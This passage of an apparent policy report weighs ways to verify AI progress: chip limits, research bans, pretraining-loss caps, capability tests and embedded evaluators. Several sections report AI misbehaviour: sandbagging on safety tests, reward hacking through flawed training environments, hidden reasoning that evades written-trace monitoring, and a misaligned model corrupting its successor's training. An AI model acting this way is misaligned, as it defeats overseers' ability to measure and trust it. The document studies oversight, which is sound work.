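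Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing models, and inspectors would check that the chips were running those models and not training new ones.

Sixteen chips can still do a lot of training. At 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and 2×10^23 in a year. Passing 10^22 FLOP without approval would break the rules, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips. The limit would also have to fall as methods improved. If methods improved 3× a year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to one in two and a half years to give the same assurance about what an unmonitored group could build. At 16× a year, it would have to drop that far in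 one year.

The limits on research are meant to prevent this. They would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. Specialised applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

Scher and his co-authors have three worries about leaving research unrestricted. Steady algorithmic progress would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. A jump like the transformer could come with little warning. And researchers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less computing from the start.

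#### How states would check

The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. States could check on them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents.

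Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a secret programme if it has many members. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 2% chance of exposing it in any given year. A programme of 200 people would have a 98% chance of exposure within a year, one of 50 a 64% chance, and one of five only a 10% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore a good safeguard against a large state laboratory but a poor one against a handful of researchers looking for a better optimizer.

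Inspectors could also look for evidence of forbidden research in training runs. The agreement would allow only approved methods in runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had been developing new ones. This is probably the draft's most dependable check on research, because inspectors would know where to look, but it wouldn't cover groups with 16 chips or fewer.

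### Why progress in methods is so hard to reverse

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, lists fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. He rates five as "almost impossible" to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress. He considers six difficult to reverse, including losing track of existing chips, and four reversible, including states refusing to accept inspections.

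The rating makes sense because a government can confiscate a chip years after its sale but can't undo the publication of a method. If governments first agreed on a threshold in 2030, they would have to set it low enough to account for every algorithmic improvement made before then.

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he doesn't propose any for now. He recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor how people use them, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, learning more about what AI companies' models can do, and starting diplomacy. It is reasonable to choose measures that would cost relatively little today, but these would do almost nothing to slow one of the developments he considers hardest to reverse.

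### The case against limiting research

A ban would have to separate research that makes general-purpose AI more capable from other research, but many methods are useful for both general-purpose AI and other technology. A better optimizer can help train the network in a self-driving car as well as a chatbot. Better ways of filtering web pages help both language models and search engines. A narrow ban would let researchers develop a method for a permitted purpose that others could then use for a forbidden one, while a broad ban would stop much useful work. The drafters hope to do negligible harm outside AI but concede that the restrictions may have to be somewhat broad within it.

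Much of the forbidden work would also be hard to detect. About half of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, half the number the agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. Larger tests would be possible but slow. A confirmation run of 10^23 FLOP, like the one in the earlier research example, would take 16 chips about six months.

States would have more ways to evade the rules than individuals. Barnett points out that a government unwilling to let inspectors into its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research programmes. Even if it had no such programme, its rivals could not be sure of that. Researchers could also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. But few people can advance the frontier of AI research, so a government might find it hard to recruit the best of them in secret.

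Barnett expects restrictions focused on people to be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Sixteen chips could run 160 copies of the AI researcher in the earlier example, and one person could supervise them. Governments would then have to monitor how people run trained models, which is much harder than monitoring training. In late 2026 AI systems were still poor at inventing training methods, so interviews with human researchers remain useful for now.

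These measures would also restrict civil liberties. The drafters acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computers. They reply that a company or government that controlled superintelligence could gain far more power, and that shared international control and narrowly defined powers would reduce the risk of abuse. This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who think it is many decades away would be accepting surveillance now for a distant benefit.

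These objections show that some banned research would continue, but a ban could still be useful. Most researchers would obey the law, and companies could no longer openly hire people for banned work or sell the results. If a ban slowed progress from 3× to 1.5× a year, a tenfold safety margin would last 68 months instead of 25. Nobody knows whether a ban would slow progress by that much.

### Plan A and published methods

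The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed a slowdown in which researchers would publish better methods instead of keeping them secret. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the proposal, called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

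Under Plan A, the United States and China would first bring almost all AI chips under control. *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would trace existing chips partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed data centres, and each could send auditors to inspect the other's centres.

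Companies could continue to train models in these centres, but nearly all their research would be public. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, names buying time and "total research transparency" as its first two principles. He wants AI projects to stop keeping secrets for competitive reasons. If competitors could copy every new method immediately, companies would have less reason to race for the next one. Publication would also help monitors, who can judge a model's capability from the size of its training run much better when they know the method.

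Plan A would also slow progress in methods, but by regulating work on large clusters rather than stopping researchers from sharing ideas. Regulators would steer companies towards improving their models mainly with larger training runs, because a hidden project could copy a published method more easily than it could build a data centre.

#### What low training costs mean for the plan

The plan works only if hidden projects have too few chips to make dangerous use of the published methods. The missing 1.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would be about 300,000 chips. If one state secretly held all of these, and each was about as fast as an H100, it could perform 10^26 FLOP in ten days. With a tenth of them, it would need about 95 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP.

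backslashN raised this problem on the day after Anthropic's disclosure. Another commenter in the same discussion concluded that hidden projects would be easier than the plan's authors had assumed, so the slowdown could not last as long. The commenter also suspected that better methods are easier to find than the authors thought, which matters more when everyone has to publish them.

Plan A's supporters can reply that the licensed projects would keep getting larger. If these projects used 10^28 FLOP for a training run, a hidden project with 300,000 chips would need more than two and a half years to match it. Their growth would help stop the hidden project from overtaking them, but it wouldn't stop that project from building a model that is dangerous in itself. MIRI's drafters similarly argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just on their share of the total.

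Adding more licensed chips also creates a risk. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan would accumulate "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that the rules keep out of the most dangerous research. Governments could quickly redirect it if the agreement collapsed. The paper accepts that a version that mainly limited computing power rather than methods could address this concern and would be easier to enforce. But methods would then improve faster, and each improvement would let the owners of the missing 1.5% do more with their chips.

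## Measuring AI capabilities directly

Chip counts, compute thresholds and limits on research all concern what goes into a model. A government could instead measure the model itself, by checking how well it predicts text or what it can do in tests, or learn about it from the people who built it. Direct measurements include the effect of a better method even if nobody outside the developer knows about it, but most of them need the developer's help.

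### A common limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

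Suppose the companies chose a first limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI's strongest model was at 0.732 in November, so the company could keep improving its base models until one reached 0.70. It would then have to stop until it could show, for example, that its monitoring caught 99 out of 100 attempts by a model to break the rules.

According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because one number summarises a wide range of abilities and doesn't saturate as easily as benchmark scores. A falling loss can also be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful if that stage brings its own risks.

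A loss limit would also avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold, because loss measures how good a base model is no matter how little compute it took to train. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks loss is much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

It is harder to know where to set the limit. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who remarks that nobody has correctly predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of transformative capabilities between losses of 0.70 and 0.68 is a prediction of this kind.

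Only the developer can take the measurement, because customers use the model after post-training. A monitor would have to trust the developer's figure or get permission to run the base model.

### Making losses comparable

Applying one limit to different companies requires measuring their models on the same scale, but OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text in different units. Mowshowitz adds that differences in tokenizers, training data and training methods also change the score.

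A fairly simple way to solve the tokenizer problem is to divide the total loss on a passage by its number of characters instead of tokens. The companies could also agree to use the same text. But it would have to be text that no model had trained on, so an independent evaluator would have to keep it secret and run each company's base model on it. Even then, the choice of text could favour one company. For example, a text that was mostly code would suit a developer that had trained its models mostly on code.

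Without a shared text, the companies could try to match their loss scales using capability scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scored 127 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 176.4 and 179.4. Between the older and newer models, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.143 and Anthropic's by 0.042, so a given fall in Anthropic's loss corresponds to a fall about 3.4 times as large in OpenAI's. A limit of 0.70 for OpenAI would then correspond to about 0.219 for Anthropic, slightly below the 0.225 of Anthropic's strongest internal model.

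This conversion assumes that both companies gained equally from post-training, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also relies on capability scores, and if companies trusted those scores enough to base a limit on them, they could limit the scores directly.

Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if the numbers aren't comparable between companies at first, because the change in loss from one model to the next within a company matters most. That is enough for a company that wants to pace its own work, but rivals in an agreement would want comparable numbers, since each has to believe that the other's limit is as strict as its own.

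### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that companies must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. He also calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

First, loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable by Anthropic's index scores. Caputo (2025) had already pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. A loss limit corrects for better pretraining methods but still depends on that assumption.

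Developers could also make their losses look worse than necessary. Near the end of pretraining, a developer normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, which lowers the loss. 机器之心 reports that, according to Kaplan, a developer could change this schedule, add other training goals, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. The reported loss would rise, but the model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Kaplan doesn't assume deliberate cheating, since ordinary commercial choices would also tend to raise reported losses once a low loss became a disadvantage.

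Even a small distortion in a developer's reported loss would matter. If the loss were 0.02 higher than it could have been, the developer could hide about a month and a half of progress at the rate OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, or eleven months at the slower rate of earlier years.

Kaplan thinks capability scores are harder to manipulate than pretraining loss. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making it worse. To get a lower capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to catch a lie. This is a good argument about companies that drift into distorting a measure, but it is weaker for a company determined to cheat, which could train a model to do badly only when it recognises a test.

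#### Whether a loss limit would make training riskier

Kaplan's last objection is that companies at the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. They could start with smaller, cheaper base models and do much more training afterwards, or even move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit.

He thinks this could be more dangerous than better pretraining. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically scored tasks. If an environment's scoring is flawed, a model can learn to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Such flaws contributed to some of Anthropic's recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

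Kaplan also published audit results for four models that entered post-training in the same round. The stronger the base model, the lower its score for misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested and may have behaved better because of it. The comparison also doesn't test his claim directly. To do that, Anthropic would need to train a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning and a large one with little until both were equally capable, then see which behaves worse.

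OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk, that a model with stronger pretraining may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down. Developers rely on reading the written reasoning to monitor their models. OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models companies use as monitors can improve at the same pace. Neither company has published evidence that settles which stage of training is more dangerous to leave unlimited.

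Lorica (2026) warns in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies waiting at a pretraining limit can keep looking for better training methods. If they saved up those methods and used them all when the limit rose, loss could fall suddenly, as it may have done when OpenAI worked through its backlog in 2026.

#### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also have companies track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people still are. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release.

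He also supports Amodei's idea of a cooling-off period. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait a number of days before using it to develop stronger AI. Evaluators could test the model during that time.

### What capability tests can pick up

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes one of the more realistic kinds. To estimate how much a model would help with a biological attack, evaluators could ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success rates would show how much the model helped. Some developers specify in advance which results would lead them to delay a model or add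 safeguards.

Tests like these measure gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and software tools, if the evaluators use them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and to October 2024 on METR's time horizon. The loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat for most of that period, so a monitor who tracked only that loss would have reported a stall.

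Anyone can test a model that its developer has released, so testing released models is the only direct way to measure a rival's AI capabilities without its consent. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier without inspectors in China.

#### Tests wear out

When the best models get nearly everything right, a test shows only that they have reached a certain level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce research results, on which they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the upper limit fifteen months later. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, but this was close to the longest duration METR could measure with its tasks at the time.

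METR's newer tasks measure horizons of up to 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a set of tasks that could measure up to 100 hours would be outdated in about seven months. To find out how long each task takes a human, evaluators would also need skilled people to spend up to two and a half working weeks on a single task.

This is a particular problem for safety decisions, which depend on knowing what a model can't do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that companies justify releasing models partly by setting an upper limit on the risk. A test that the model passes easily can't establish that limit. The essay suggests using problems that nobody has solved, such as the open problems in FrontierMath. Their answers can't leak into training data because nobody knows them. But success on unsolved mathematics is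 weak evidence of whether a model could help build a weapon, and unsolved problems don't form an even scale for measuring steady progress.

#### Models may do worse than they can

A model may be able to do more than its test score shows, for example if evaluators didn't give it enough time or the right tools. A developer facing a limit on capabilities might prefer not to help evaluators find better tools.

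A model may also perform worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results in which language models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capability. This is a second-hand report in a short forum post, but the concern is reasonable, since Anthropic's audit found that its strongest released model was also the best at noticing tests. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't easily tell a weak model from a strong one that is sandbagging.

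#### Results may come too late

Evaluators usually test a finished model, but a developer can measure loss during pretraining. In the earlier example of preventive sabotage, a government had to recognise a dangerous 100-day training run within its first 50 days, so a test of the finished model would come at least 50 days too late.

The delay is longer for outsiders who have to wait for a release. Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its index, according to 机器之心. In early December, its strongest released model was still Fable 5.2, at 179.4, and its newest internal model had reached 186.3. The 6.9-point gap is about six months of progress if the frontier advances by 14 points a year. Someone who tested only Anthropic's public models in December would have underestimated what the company had already achieved in September.

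Public tests also can't show how much AI is helping to develop the next model. Anthropic writes that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model's final version shortly before release isn't enough. It points out that some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For instance, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor's training. The Hugging Face incident also began much earlier in development than the final tests.

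Apollo Research adds that safety depends on the company as well as the model. An evaluator with access can check whether the company monitors every copy of a model and how staff respond when one behaves badly. A monitor tracking the pace of progress could use the same access to identify the strongest internal model and learn how much computing it took to train and how much of the company's research is done by AI.

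In September 2026, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research welcomes the promise but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It wants developers to make specific safety claims that evaluators try to confirm or disprove in public reports. Apollo Research has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work itself, but the weaknesses it describes in late testing are real.

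The problem is harder between rival states, because neither wants the other's experts near its best models. Scher and Thiergart discuss how one state could test another's model without receiving a copy. The model would run on chips with a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Inspectors would also check that the tested model was the one the state was training or using, because the state could otherwise submit a weaker one.

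The two researchers expect basic versions of this soon, but warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Even secure chips would not prevent a model from underperforming on the tests, or keep the tests from becoming less useful over time.

They also suggest that an AI system both states trust could carry out the evaluation and report only the agreed result. This could protect secrets even better, but it depends on advances in AI, and the states would first have to agree on a system to trust.

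### When a rival refuses access

If a state releases no models and admits no evaluators, its rivals can rely only on chip counts and intelligence from other sources, such as people who work on its AI projects, stolen files and intercepted messages.

If a source inside the project passed on the loss of each new model, the government would learn a great deal from a few digits, but it would also need to know what text the project had used.

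Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes can verify many kinds of claim, including those about models, development practices and chip production. But they are writing about states that have signed an agreement. Inspectors can interview a rival's researchers only if the rival's government allows it, and that government could choose who attends and tell them what to say. Whistleblowers don't need their government's permission, but they are more likely to come forward if an agreement protects them. A government can also use spies without a rival's consent, but it can't count on having one in the right place.

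The earlier calculation for a hardware alarm also works for human sources. Suppose the rival again has a 5% chance each year of making a leap, and when it makes one, sources report it 30% of the time.

| Years without a leap in which sources report one | Chance of a leap after a report | Chance of a leap after no report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 3.9% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why human sources can be much more informative than the hardware alarm, which raised the chance to only 9.5%. If the alarm also sounded, and its errors were independent of the sources' errors, the chance would rise from 61% to 76%.

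False reports can come from sources who want money or asylum, or from a rival that wants to look stronger than it is. Honest sources may misunderstand what they have seen, especially if the project tells each team only what it needs to know. If AI systems come to do most of the research, there will also be fewer people to ask.

#### Following the researchers

Governments can also follow the careers of known researchers without anyone's permission. If thirty specialists in training methods stopped publishing and moved to the same state laboratory within a few months, a rival government would have good reason to look more closely. Their earlier papers might suggest what the laboratory was working on.

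This kind of evidence also has ordinary explanations, since companies often hire whole teams and many keep their methods secret for commercial reasons. A gathering of experts shows that a project is trying something, but not whether it has succeeded. It also gives no warning about a laboratory that already employs everyone it needs.

### How the measures compare

The best measures of capability require cooperation from the party being measured. Scher and Thiergart similarly think that verification in general is probably feasible but needs substantial political will and some participation from the monitored countries.

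| Measure | When the result comes | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Often before training starts, since large sites take many months to build | None for large visible sites, inspections for a full count | Better methods leave the count unchanged |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining or soon after | The developer's own figures, or permission to run the base model | Leaves out reinforcement learning, and developers can distort it |
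| Evaluations of released models | After release | None | The strongest models may still be private |
| Evaluations of internal models | After training, or during it if evaluators work inside the company | Roughly that of an employee | Tests wear out, and models may underperform |
| Human sources | At unpredictable times | None for spies and whistleblowers, the state's consent for interviews | Sources may be wrong, dishonest or missing |

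Chip counts are the only measure in the table that can regularly give early warning about an uncooperative state. Evaluations of internal models give a much better picture of capability, but a state secretly planning a bid for dominance has strong reason to refuse them. If the state had signed an agreement to allow evaluations, its refusal would be informative. Without an agreement, most states would refuse anyway, so their rivals would learn little from a refusal.

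### The White House accord

American companies have promised some cooperation at home. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

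- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

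If the companies keep their word, someone outside each company will check how it monitors its models during training, which is earlier than pre-release testing. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said discussing the use of loss could help with this.

But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers only vaguely to future laws and that Amodei called it just "a start". The companies still have to agree on what to measure and at what level they would stop.

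The accord does even less for monitoring between states. No Chinese company signed it, so the United States learns nothing from it about Chinese projects. China learns nothing about American ones either, because the auditors report to the companies' own boards.
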